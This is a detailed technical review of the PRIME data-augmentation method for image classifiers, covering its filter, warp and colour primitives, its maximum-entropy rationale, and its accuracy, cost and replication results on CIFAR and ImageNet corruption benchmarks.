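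The result is N independent Gaussian weights with variance σ², whose joint entropy is $\tfrac N2\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Modas and colleagues derive it using the equipartition theorem of statistical physics, under which the energy of a system in equilibrium divides equally among its quadratic terms.

Filter energy stands in for the quantity that matters, which is how much the picture changes. Modas and colleagues link the two by an inequality:

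$$\mathbb E\,\|\omega'*x\|_2^2\;\le\;\|x\|_1^2\;\mathbb E\,\|\omega'\|_2^2.$$

This gives only an upper limit. If the weights are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared change is exactly K²σ² times the squared norm of the image, apart from effects at the edges.

At the greatest strength, σ = 4, the typical change therefore has a norm 12 times that of the image. Modas and colleagues include δ to keep the output close to the original, but its weight of 1 is small compared with random weights that have a standard deviation of 4. In a uniform mid-grey region, such a filter produces a value between black and white only about 7% of the time. The code must bring the other values back into range, presumably by clipping them, so many different filters produce the same black or white patch.

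### The spatial primitive

The spatial primitive moves the contents of the picture by a small random displacement τ′ that varies from place to place:

$$\tau(x)(r)=x\big(r+\tau'(r)\big),\qquad \tau'(r)=\sum_{i^2+j^2\le K^2}\beta_{i,j}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\,\sin(\pi j r_2).$$

The coordinates r₁ and r₂ run from 0 to 1 across the picture. Every sine term is zero at the borders, so the edges of the picture stay in place. Terms with small i and j bend large areas gently, and higher terms add finer ripples, up to a limit set by K. The random coefficients have variance σ²/(i² + j²), so a larger σ tends to produce larger displacements.

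Petrini, Favero and colleagues devised these warps in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) to measure networks, not to train them. They compared how much a network's output changes under a smooth warp and under random noise of the same magnitude. Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, networks that were less sensitive to warps relative to noise tended to have lower test errors, with a correlation of 0.97. This correlation is a reason to want stability under warps, but it doesn't show that training on warps improves accuracy.

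The variance comes from the same argument as for the filter, with a different measure of strength. Petrini and colleagues fix how steeply the displacement changes across the picture. For one of its two components, this quantity is

$$\int|\nabla\tau'|^2=\frac{\pi^2}{4}\sum_{i,j}(i^2+j^2)\,\beta_{i,j}^2.$$

It is again a sum of squares, this time of the rescaled coefficients $\sqrt{i^2+j^2}\,\beta_{i,j}$. Maximum entropy makes these independent Gaussians with equal variance, so the variance of $\beta_{i,j}$ is proportional to $1/(i^2+j^2)$. Fine ripples have smaller amplitudes because they stretch the image more for the same displacement.

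The typical displacement should be at least about half a pixel, or the warp has no visible effect. The warp should also be one-to-one, because otherwise it can break an object into separate pieces. According to Petrini and colleagues, this requires σ² to be well below $(8/\pi^3)/K^2$. For a 224-pixel picture with K = 10, that limit is about 0.0026, far above the σ² of about 0.00001 needed for a typical displacement of one pixel.

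Modas and colleagues list a cut-off of K = 500 for ImageNet, which removes nothing. On a 224-pixel grid, i and j go up to 224, so $\sqrt{i^2+j^2}$ never exceeds 317. Their K = 100 for CIFAR's 32-pixel images also removes nothing, since the maximum there is 45. They say they followed the ranges of Petrini and colleagues, whose main measurements used cut-offs of no more than 30 on ImageNet. The listed values may be upper limits, with the code drawing smaller cut-offs. If they are the actual settings, K does not make the warps any smoother.

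### The colour primitive and why it can look like noise

The colour primitive changes each colour value according to a random curve:

$$\gamma(x)(r)=x(r)+\sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n\odot\sin\big(\pi n\,x(r)\big).$$

The values x(r) lie between 0 and 1. Each β_n holds three independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and ⊙ applies one to each colour channel, so red, green and blue follow separate curves. Black and white stay fixed because every sine is zero at 0 and at 1. K sets the frequency of the fastest ripple, and σ sets the height of the ripples.

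On ImageNet, using all frequencies up to 500 would take too much memory, so Modas and colleagues use 20 consecutive frequencies starting at a random point. At σ = 0.05, this typically shifts values by 0.16, or about 40 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Using all 500 would shift them five times as far.

A curve with slow ripples changes the tones of a photograph as an editing program might. With fast ripples, however, the sine can change sign at nearly every one of the 256 levels in each channel of a digital picture. Neighbouring levels differ by 1/255, so at frequency n the argument of the sine advances by πn/255 from one level to the next. At n = 250 this is 0.98π, almost half a cycle.

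Suppose that β₂₅₀ is 0.05 and the other coefficients are zero. Level 127 rises by 12.7 to about 140, and level 128 falls by the same amount to about 115, so two greys that looked identical are now clearly different. In a photograph of a clear sky, adjacent pixels often differ randomly by one or two levels because of faint camera noise. The colour primitive turns these invisible differences into coarse grain, even though it adds no noise of its own.

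For k from 0 to 255, frequencies above 255 repeat the lower ones with the sign reversed:

$$\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi(510-n)k}{255}\Big)=-\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi nk}{255}\Big).$$

On an 8-bit picture, frequency 500 therefore acts like frequency 10 and gives a smooth curve. The grain comes from the middle of the range, between n = 128 and n = 382, where neighbouring levels tend to move in opposite directions. About half of the frequencies fall in this range. The repetition is exact only for unprocessed pictures, because a filter or warp earlier in the chain leaves values between the 256 levels.

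Unlike real sensor noise, this grain shifts every pixel with the same value in a channel by the same amount, so an area of uniform color stays uniform. Networks trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks much the same, so training on this grain may not protect a network against sensor noise.

On CIFAR the primitive produces hardly any grain. Its highest ripple frequency there is 10, which puts neighbouring levels only about 7 degrees apart in the cycle, so they shift together. The typical shift at full strength is less than 6 levels. PRIME also raises accuracy on noisy CIFAR pictures, so those gains must come from something else.

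### One picture through the algorithm

PRIME draws from the model with n = 3 chains of up to m = 3 steps. At every step it chooses with equal probability among the filter, the warp, the recolouring and doing nothing, and it draws a fresh strength for the chosen primitive. Suppose that a picture x gets these chains:

- Chain 1 filters the picture, does nothing, and then recolours it.
- Chain 2 warps the picture twice and then does nothing.
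- Chain 3 does nothing three times.

PRIME then draws four weights that add up to 1, one for the original and one for each chain. If they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the finished picture is

$$\tilde x=0.2\,x+0.4\,\gamma(\omega(x))+0.3\,\tau_2(\tau_1(x))+0.1\,x.$$

The original supplies 30% of the final image, including 10% through the third chain, which left it unchanged. Over its three steps, a chain applies no primitives with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, one with probability 9/64, two with probability 27/64 and three with probability 27/64. Most chains therefore apply two or three primitives, whereas AugMix chains are equally likely to have a length of one, two or three.

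The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution that makes all combinations equally likely, so the original has an average weight of 1/4. Idle chains raise its average share of a PRIME picture to 0.26, about half its share in AugMix. The weight on the original itself is below 0.1 in 27% of draws, so a PRIME picture can contain very little of it.

Mixing produces images that no single chain can. For example, the average of an object and its shifted copy looks blurred, even though neither copy is. Mixing also pulls extreme results back towards the original, which matters more in PRIME than in AugMix because PRIME's filters can be so strong.

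PRIME can also use AugMix's consistency loss. Modas and colleagues left it out of their main results on full ImageNet to save computation. In their code repository, they report a later run with the loss, which had higher corruption accuracy (56.4% versus 55.0%) but lower clean accuracy (75.3% versus 77.0%).

### How much of the maximum-entropy claim survives

Maximum entropy determines the shape of a distribution once its strength is fixed, but not the strength itself. Modas and colleagues chose the largest σ for the filter and the recolouring by eye, allowing as much distortion as they could while the pictures' content stayed recognisable. The chosen strengths gave close to the best corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-10 a fifth of the chosen strength worked best.

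A transformed image can also have recognisable content but the wrong label. Hendrycks and colleagues show in *AugMix* that changing the colours can turn a picture of one bird species into a convincing picture of another. PRIME's recolouring carries the same risk for classes that differ mainly in colour.

PRIME also draws σ uniformly between a minimum and the chosen maximum, so that training does not rely on one strength. For the filter, σ then ranges from 0 to 4, and each weight has a mean square of 16/3. The maximum-entropy property holds for each fixed σ but not when σ varies, because nine independent Gaussian weights with the same mean square would have higher entropy. PRIME's weights all share one σ, so a large value for one makes large values for the others more likely. Extreme values are also more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance, and the fourth moment is 1.8 times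 as large.

PRIME draws σ uniformly, which is the maximum-entropy choice for a quantity known only to lie in an interval. But it could equally have drawn σ² or the logarithm of σ uniformly, and each choice gives a different distribution of filters. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the variable used to describe it, so a uniform distribution has the "least bias" only with respect to the chosen variable.

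The colour formula drops the frequency weighting of the spatial one. A derivation parallel to the warp's would give β_n a variance proportional to 1/n². Modas and colleagues found that this made the curves so smooth that the change was almost invisible, and they gave all frequencies the same variance. The new version is still a maximum-entropy distribution, but under another constraint. Equal variances follow if one fixes the average squared shift in colour,

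$$\int_0^1\big(\gamma(x)-x\big)^2dx=\frac12\sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n^2,$$

and ignores how steep the curve is. What the change gives up is smoothness, which Modas and colleagues had justified on the ground that most natural processes are smooth. With the weighting in place, frequency 250 would have 1/250 of the standard deviation of frequency 1, and the grain would all but vanish. The noise-like effect therefore exists because they departed from their own principle.

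Using only 20 frequencies at a time is another departure. The coefficients within a run are still independent Gaussians, but over many draws they become dependent because neighbouring frequencies tend to be included or left out together.

The maximum entropy principle applies to each primitive separately. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of mixing on the whole space of images is harder to quantify, and they do not claim that finished PRIME images have maximum entropy. The principle is best seen as a way to derive simple formulas with few settings. It explains why the filter weights are Gaussian, but it does not determine the strengths, the colour variances or the mixing weights.

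Premise 4 has the weakest theoretical support. Modas and colleagues point to mathematical bounds on generalisation that favour high entropy, but entropy measures only how varied the transformations are, not how they affect the classifier. A filter that hardly affects the network's output counts as much as one that changes the label. The filters' low dimension probably helps. Small random changes to EDSR's 1.4 million weights did little to improve the classifier that Calian and colleagues trained, but a 3-by-3 filter has only nine weights, so a random draw will almost always produce one of the few combinations that matter, such as those that blur or sharpen.

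## How much accuracy PRIME restores at each severity, and at what price

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, Modas and colleagues trained PRIME networks with the same set-up as the standard ones (a ResNet-18 and 100 passes) but added AugMix's consistency loss. For full ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 that had already finished ordinary training and fine-tuned it on PRIME pictures in smaller steps (a maximum learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.2), without the consistency loss. They took their standard, AugMix and DeepAugment networks for ImageNet from RobustBench, so the ImageNet methods did not all share one training recipe.

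The table gives accuracy in per cent at each severity. The paper has no DeepAugment results for the CIFAR sets.

| Test set | Training | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.0 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| | AugMix | 95.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 88.6 |
| | PRIME | 94.2 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
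| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.7 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| | AugMix | 78.2 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| | PRIME | 78.4 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 60.5 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 88.0 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 37.2 | 27.0 | 49.7 |
| | AugMix | 88.7 | 80.4 | 71.8 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 37.2 | 60.7 |
| | DeepAugment | 86.3 | 81.2 | 75.4 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 50.8 | 67.7 |
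| | PRIME | 85.9 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 71.6 |
| | DeepAugment and PRIME | 84.9 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 65.5 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1 | 60.6 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 39.2 |
| | AugMix | 77.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 51.1 | 39.1 | 26.5 | 48.3 |
| | DeepAugment | 76.7 | 69.0 | 61.7 | 55.4 | 44.9 | 32.1 | 52.6 |
| | PRIME | 77.0 | 68.9 | 63.1 | 56.9 | 48.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 |
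| | DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 61.6 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 59.9 |

### Points gained and share restored

On ImageNet, PRIME gains 8.3, 13.3, 17.1, 20.6 and 19.6 points at severities 1 to 5. The gains are larger at high severities, but they restore a shrinking share of the standard network's losses, which grow faster, from 15.5 points at severity 1 to 58.1 at severity 5. The next table divides each gain by the standard network's loss at the same severity. These shares are calculated from the published accuracies, and Modas and colleagues do not report them.

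| Test set | Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 75% | 76% | 74% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| | PRIME | 71% | 74% | 76% | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | AugMix | 66% | 61% | 58% | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| | PRIME | 73% | 71% | 69% | 65% | 61% | 66% |
| ImageNet-100 | AugMix | 48% | 40% | 37% | 26% | 17% | 29% |
| | DeepAugment | 53% | 53% | 53% | 47% | 39% | 47% |
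| | PRIME | 57% | 61% | 62% | 58% | 51% | 57% |
| | DeepAugment and PRIME | 59% | 66% | 70% | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| ImageNet | AugMix | 39% | 32% | 31% | 24% | 15% | 25% |
| | DeepAugment | 54% | 45% | 43% | 36% | 24% | 36% |
| | PRIME | 54% | 51% | 47% | 43% | 34% | 43% |
| | DeepAugment and PRIME | 66% | 63% | 60% | 57% | 48% | 56% |

The share of lost accuracy that PRIME restores falls steadily with severity on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it hardly changes, and the small rise after severity 1 means little because one point of accuracy at severity 1 changes the share by 13 points. On ImageNet-100 the share peaks at middle severities, partly because PRIME lowers clean accuracy on that dataset to 85.9%. Even if corruption did not affect it at all, a network with that clean accuracy could restore at most 86% of the loss at severity 1 and 97% at severity 5.

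Some of the accuracy lost at severity 5 probably can't be restored, because the corruption often hides the object. That can't fully explain the 34% restored on ImageNet, since PRIME restores 51% on ImageNet-100 under the same corruptions. The ImageNet network also has to distinguish ten times as many classes, and it was trained without the consistency loss. The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

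On ImageNet, the PRIME network is 48.3% accurate at severity 4 and 37.6% at severity 5, close to the standard network's accuracy at severities 2 and 3, respectively. PRIME thus offsets roughly two levels of severity on ImageNet. It offsets nearly three on ImageNet-100 and three or slightly more on the CIFAR sets. The PRIME network still mislabels more than 60% of ImageNet pictures at severity 5.

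The choice among the three methods matters much less when corruption is mild. On ImageNet, PRIME leads AugMix by 2.2 points at severity 1 and by 11.1 at severity 5. DeepAugment leads PRIME by 0.1 points at severity 1 but trails it by 5.5 at severity 5. On CIFAR-10, AugMix leads PRIME by 0.3 points at severity 1 and 0.2 at severity 2, so PRIME's advantage comes entirely from severities 3 to 5.

Combining DeepAugment with PRIME gives the highest mean accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-100. DeepAugment with AugMix, the fair comparison for that pair, scores 58.1% on ImageNet and 73.1% on ImageNet-100, more than PRIME alone on either. Replacing AugMix with PRIME in the combination adds 1.8 points on both datasets. Without DeepAugment, the same replacement adds 6.7 points on ImageNet and 10.9 on ImageNet-100, so DeepAugment evidently provides much of the accuracy that PRIME gains over AugMix.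 PRIME's remaining advantage is mainly at severity 5, where its combination with DeepAugment leads by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 5.6 on ImageNet-100. At severity 1 on ImageNet-100, the combination with AugMix leads by 0.7 points.

### The price in clean accuracy

Compared with standard training, PRIME lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100, but raises it by 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on ImageNet.

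The rise in clean accuracy on ImageNet, from 76.1% to 77.0%, is probably not due to PRIME's transformations, because the PRIME network had 100 passes of fine-tuning on top of its ordinary training and the standard network had none. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) compares a standard ResNet-50 with a PRIME one, each trained from scratch for 90 passes. The standard network reached 75.6% clean accuracy and the PRIME network 72.1%.

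DeepAugment shows a similar split. Modas and colleagues took their fine-tuning procedure from the DeepAugment paper, and the RobustBench network, presumably fine-tuned the same way, gained 0.6 points on clean ImageNet pictures. In the experiments of Calian and colleagues, which used smaller training pictures, DeepAugment lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), the drop was 4.4 points. These studies differ in other ways too, but they suggest that starting from a fully trained network preserves several points of clean accuracy. A single figure for the clean accuracy lost to an augmentation method therefore means little without the training recipe.

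On ImageNet-100 the consistency loss accounts for more than half of the clean cost but only a small part of the benefit:

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.0 | 49.7 | – |
| PRIME without the consistency loss | 87.1 | 68.8 | 50% |
| PRIME with the consistency loss | 85.9 | 71.6 | 57% |

Training on PRIME's images alone raises accuracy by 19.1 points on corrupted images and lowers it by 0.9 on clean ones. Adding the loss term raises corruption accuracy by another 2.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 1.2. In the later ImageNet run by Modas and colleagues, adding it raised corruption accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7. On Tiny ImageNet, however, Vaish and colleagues found that it raised PRIME's corruption accuracy from 39.7% to 41.2% and left clean accuracy about the same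 (63.1% and 63.2%).

The consistency loss also affects the comparison with DeepAugment, which does not normally use it. On ImageNet-100, PRIME leads DeepAugment by 3.9 points with the loss and by 1.1 without it. Most of the 3.9-point lead therefore comes from the loss, which PRIME takes from AugMix.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many of the pictures a classifier meets are corrupted. If a method costs C points on clean pictures and gains G points on corrupted ones, it raises overall accuracy once the corrupted fraction exceeds

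$$p=\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

For PRIME on ImageNet-100, with C = 2.1 and G = 21.9, the threshold is 9%. If all the corrupted pictures are at severity 1, G is only 8.2 and the threshold rises to 20%. For the ResNet-50 that Vaish and colleagues trained from scratch, which gained 10.0 points under corruption, it is 26%. Adding the consistency loss on ImageNet pays only if more than about 55% of pictures are corrupted. (The calculation assumes that errors on clean and corrupted pictures matter equally and that the corruptions resemble the benchmark's.)

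### How strong the transformations should be

In adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbations, larger perturbations are known to make the network more robust to them but less accurate on clean pictures. Modas and colleagues tested whether PRIME has the same trade-off. They multiplied the strengths σ of all three primitives by a common factor α and trained a new ResNet-18 for each value of α. They tried 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10, and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. To save time, they trained for only 30 passes through the training data and left out the consistency loss.

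Raising α, which strengthens the transformations, at first increased corruption accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Corruption accuracy peaked at α of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on ImageNet-100. Beyond the peak, both accuracies declined slightly, so there is a tradeoff between them only below it.

PRIME's default setting, α = 1, gives the highest accuracy on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-10 the strengths chosen by eye were about five times too large. Reducing α to 0.2 lowers the filter's maximum σ from 4 to 0.8, and the norm of the typical change it makes from 12 times the image's norm to 2.4 times. The CIFAR-10 results in the main table may therefore understate the accuracy PRIME can reach on both clean and corrupted images.

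It is hard to say how far short it falls. The best strength may be lower in a 30-pass run than in a 100-pass run, because a network probably needs longer to learn from heavily distorted pictures. The experiment also scaled all three primitives together, so we can't tell which of them was too strong. Choosing α = 0.2 for its CIFAR-10-C score would also mean tuning on the test set.

Clean accuracy and robustness can trade off within one method without trading off between methods. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* compared five augmentation methods on four datasets and found only a weak correlation between the two. Every combination of gains and losses occurred, including methods that raised both and methods that lowered both. Modas and colleagues report that AugMix and PRIME each raise both on CIFAR-100.

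### Training time, memory and stored copies

On ImageNet-100, training took 1.27 times as long with PRIME as with standard training, and 1.20 times as long with AugMix. Modas and colleagues did not time DeepAugment, which generates its images before training starts.

They quote 1.27 when discussing networks trained with the consistency loss and networks trained without it, although the loss makes a network process three versions of every picture. Vaish and colleagues measured arithmetic operations and memory instead of hours. They found that PRIME without the loss needs no more calculation in the network than standard training but 2.5 times the memory. AugMix with the loss needs three times the calculation and 2.66 times the memory. If preparing the pictures takes longer than processing them, some of the extra calculation doesn't add to the running time, which might explain the modest ratios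 on ImageNet-100.

PRIME probably increases training time by a larger proportion for a small network, which spends less time on each picture. *Growing Efficient Accurate and Robust Neural Networks on the Edge* (2024) trains compact networks by enlarging them in stages, and also reports that PRIME is more computationally demanding than AugMix. On CIFAR-10, one network grown on PRIME pictures took 458 minutes and 1,410 kilojoules to train, compared with 31 minutes and 241 kilojoules for a small network trained on clean pictures. The growing procedure accounts for an unknown part of that difference.

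PRIME trains faster than worst-case methods such as AugMax. Modas and colleagues estimate that AugMax is roughly ten times slower because it uses ten search steps, and they note that it also trained for twice as many passes. The estimate fits CIFAR better than ImageNet, where AugMax took only about twice as long as standard training. AugMax scores 0.5 points higher than PRIME on CIFAR-10-C and 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-100-C.

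Making the transformed pictures in advance removes the need to generate them during training. To test this approach, Modas and colleagues added one to ten PRIME copies of every picture to the training set, and made fewer passes through the larger set to keep the total number of updates the same. They used no consistency loss.

| PRIME copies on ImageNet-100 | Corruption accuracy (%) | Gain over standard training |
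|---|---|---|
| One, made in advance | 65 | 15 |
| Four, made in advance | 67.2 | 17.5 |
| New ones throughout training | 68.8 | 19.1 |

A single stored copy provides about 80% of the gain, and four provide 92%. Further copies help very little. On CIFAR-10, four copies give 88.8% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when new images are generated throughout training. Most of PRIME's benefit on these datasets therefore doesn't depend on unlimited variety, even though PRIME is designed to maximize variety.

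However, four copies of full ImageNet would require storing about 5.1 million pictures, twice as many as DeepAugment stores. With its two stored copies, DeepAugment reaches 67.7% on ImageNet-100, slightly more than PRIME reaches with four, though the networks may have had different numbers of updates. PRIME is more accurate than DeepAugment when it generates new pictures during training, which DeepAugment cannot do.

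### Repeats of the experiment

Modas and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread between training runs. Their code repository gives a rough idea of the variation. It lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.1% clean and 89.0% corruption accuracy, compared with 94.2% and 89.8% in the paper, and a CIFAR-100 network with 77.6% and 68.3%, compared with 78.4% and 68.2%. The repository has no explanation for the differences. Using its CIFAR-10 figure reduces PRIME's lead over AugMix in corruption accuracy from 1.2 points to 0.4.

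Two other groups have trained their own networks with PRIME: Vaish and colleagues, and Lee, Lee and Myung (2023) in *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation*. The second group used ResNet-18 networks and trained for 250 passes on the CIFAR sets and 100 on ImageNet-100. Every gain in the table is in percentage points, relative to the standard network from the same source. The shares are again calculated from the published figures.

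| Test set and network | Source | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues, paper | −0.8 | +15.8 | 75% |
| | Modas and colleagues, repository | −1.9 | +15.0 | 71% |
| | Lee and colleagues | −1.4 | +15.2 | 74% |
| | Vaish and colleagues | +0.2 | +16.1 | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues, paper | +1.7 | +16.3 | 66% |
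| | Modas and colleagues, repository | +0.9 | +16.4 | 66% |
| | Lee and colleagues | −1.5 | +19.4 | 66% |
| | Vaish and colleagues | −2.8 | +17.9 | 60% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues, paper | −2.1 | +21.9 | 57% |
| | Lee and colleagues | −1.6 | +14.5 | 42% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Modas and colleagues, paper | +0.9 | +15.8 | 43% |
| | Modas and colleagues, repository (with consistency loss) | −0.8 | +17.2 | 47% |
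| | Vaish and colleagues | −3.5 | +10.0 | 27% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Vaish and colleagues | −2.9 | +10.7 | 30% |

PRIME's gains on corrupted CIFAR images replicate well. Vaish and colleagues matched the paper's 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without the consistency loss, though with twice as many passes. Both groups found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell, whereas the paper reported a rise.

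PRIME's gain on ImageNet-100 is a third smaller in Lee and colleagues' experiment than in that of Modas and colleagues, possibly because the classes were harder. Lee and colleagues chose a different set of classes at random, and their standard network reached 81.8% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 88.0% for the standard network of Modas and colleagues.

The gap on full ImageNet is more serious, because the pictures and the network design are the same. Vaish and colleagues measured 39.2% accuracy under corruption for their standard network. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for a standard ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes. The PRIME network, however, scores 55.0% in the paper and 49.2% in the rerun.

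Fine-tuning is the most obvious explanation. Vaish and colleagues trained everything from scratch so that the standard network and the PRIME network had equal amounts of training, which better isolates the effect of the augmentation. But 90 passes may be too few for a network to learn from such varied pictures. On ImageNet-100, Modas and colleagues trained PRIME for one and a half times as long and gained another 0.9 points under corruption and 0.2 on clean pictures. A user who can start from a fully trained network and continue for another 100 passes might expect something close to the paper's 43%, while 27% is the better guide for someone training from scratch for the usual number of passes.

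PRIME still outperforms AugMix when the training recipe changes. In the rerun, it leads by 5.8 points with ResNet-50, close to the 6.7 in the paper. With ResNet-18, it leads by 12.1 points because AugMix with this network scores slightly below standard training on corrupted pictures.

Vaish and colleagues also tested PRIME on a compact convolutional transformer, which combines the local filters of networks like ResNet with a way to compare distant parts of a picture. On ImageNet, PRIME raised the model's corruption accuracy from 43.9% to 54.1%, restoring 31% of the loss, but lowered its clean accuracy from 76.4% to 73.6%. The standard version was already trained on blends of different pictures, so PRIME improved on a model that used another form of augmentation.

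Modas and colleagues released their trained networks in December 2021, so others can check the scores without repeating the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of ImageNet networks trained in different ways, lists a PRIME network with 76.99% clean accuracy, in line with the 77.0% that Modas and colleagues reported. This is apparently the released network, so the match confirms its clean score but does not show that a new training run would reach it.

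## Why the gains arise and whether they reach unfamiliar corruptions

PRIME networks never train on the benchmark's own corruptions, yet they recover 43% of the accuracy that a standard network loses on ImageNet-C and 57% on ImageNet-100-C. They may have learned to ignore low-level damage in general. Or some of PRIME's randomly transformed training images may be near-copies of the test corruptions. The gains should carry over to any kind of damage in the first case, but only to damage that resembles the training images in the second.

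### What each primitive repairs

Modas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-100 without the consistency loss, using each primitive alone, each pair, and all three. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Primitives | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
| Spectral | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
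| Spatial | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Colour | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Spectral and spatial | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Spectral and colour | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Spatial and colour | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

Filtering alone restores 38% of the lost accuracy, recolouring 27% and warping 11%. Together they restore 50%, well below the sum of the three, so their gains partly overlap. Adding each one to the other two raises corruption accuracy by 5.5 points for filtering, 4.3 for recolouring and only 1.3 for warping.

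Each primitive helps much more with some corruptions than with others. Recolouring alone lifts accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4% but slightly lowers accuracy on weather. Warping alone adds 7.6 points on blur and 2.8 on noise. This pattern suggests that the gains come more from the primitives' resemblance to particular corruptions than from a general robustness to corruption.

The gain from recolouring probably comes from the coarse grain it can produce. In an example from Modas and colleagues, a blend of a clean picture and a recoloured one looks like shot noise. Filtering also adds 33 points on noise, probably because many random filters sharpen the picture, which amplifies the faint noise already in it.

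With all three primitives, the three noise types account for 54% of the total gain, although they make up only a fifth of the benchmark. The average gain is 11 points on the other 12 types, compared with 19 across all 15.

### Where PRIME trails AugMix

The next table gives accuracy by corruption type for the main networks. As before, PRIME used the consistency loss on ImageNet-100 but not on full ImageNet. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

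| Corruption | ImageNet-100, AugMix | ImageNet-100, PRIME | ImageNet, AugMix | ImageNet, DeepAugment | ImageNet, PRIME | Share restored by PRIME, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.2 | 80.6 | 40.6 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 70% |
| Shot noise | 45.8 | 80.0 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 68% |
| Impulse noise | 43.4 | 80.1 | 37.7 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 71% |
| Defocus blur | 58.7 | 57.2 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 47.6 | 24% |
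| Glass blur | 53.3 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 25% |
| Motion blur | 69.5 | 66.2 | 53.5 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 26% |
| Zoom blur | 71.0 | 68.2 | 49.0 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 25% |
| Snow | 49.1 | 61.5 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 34% |
| Frost | 52.7 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 33% |
| Fog | 60.2 | 57.2 | 47.1 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 28% |
| Brightness | 80.7 | 81.2 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 46% |
| Contrast | 59.6 | 68.3 | 51.1 | 48.3 | 58.2 | 52% |
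| Elastic distortion | 73.3 | 73.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 56.3 | 36% |
| Pixelation | 73.6 | 82.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 47% |
| JPEG compression | 74.7 | 81.9 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 62.2 | 39% |

PRIME averages 43% on ImageNet, with about 70% for noise and about 25% for blur. It should therefore help much less with camera shake than with sensor noise.

AugMix beats PRIME on defocus, motion and zoom blur on all four of the paper's test sets. The widest gap on ImageNet is 5.1 points, on motion blur. On ImageNet-100, AugMix also leads by 3 points on fog, although the paper's text lists only blurs as exceptions there. The text also describes AugMix as slightly better on impulse noise on the CIFAR sets, but in the paper's results PRIME leads by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on CIFAR-100.

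Modas and colleagues attribute AugMix's lead over PRIME on blurs to the transformations it uses. AugMix shifts and shears whole pictures, then averages the copies, which produces a blur. PRIME's warps cannot shift a whole picture because they hold its borders in place. PRIME's filters can blur, but a plain blur needs positive weights throughout, and the eight outer weights are all positive in only one draw in 256. Even then, the filter is only three pixels wide.

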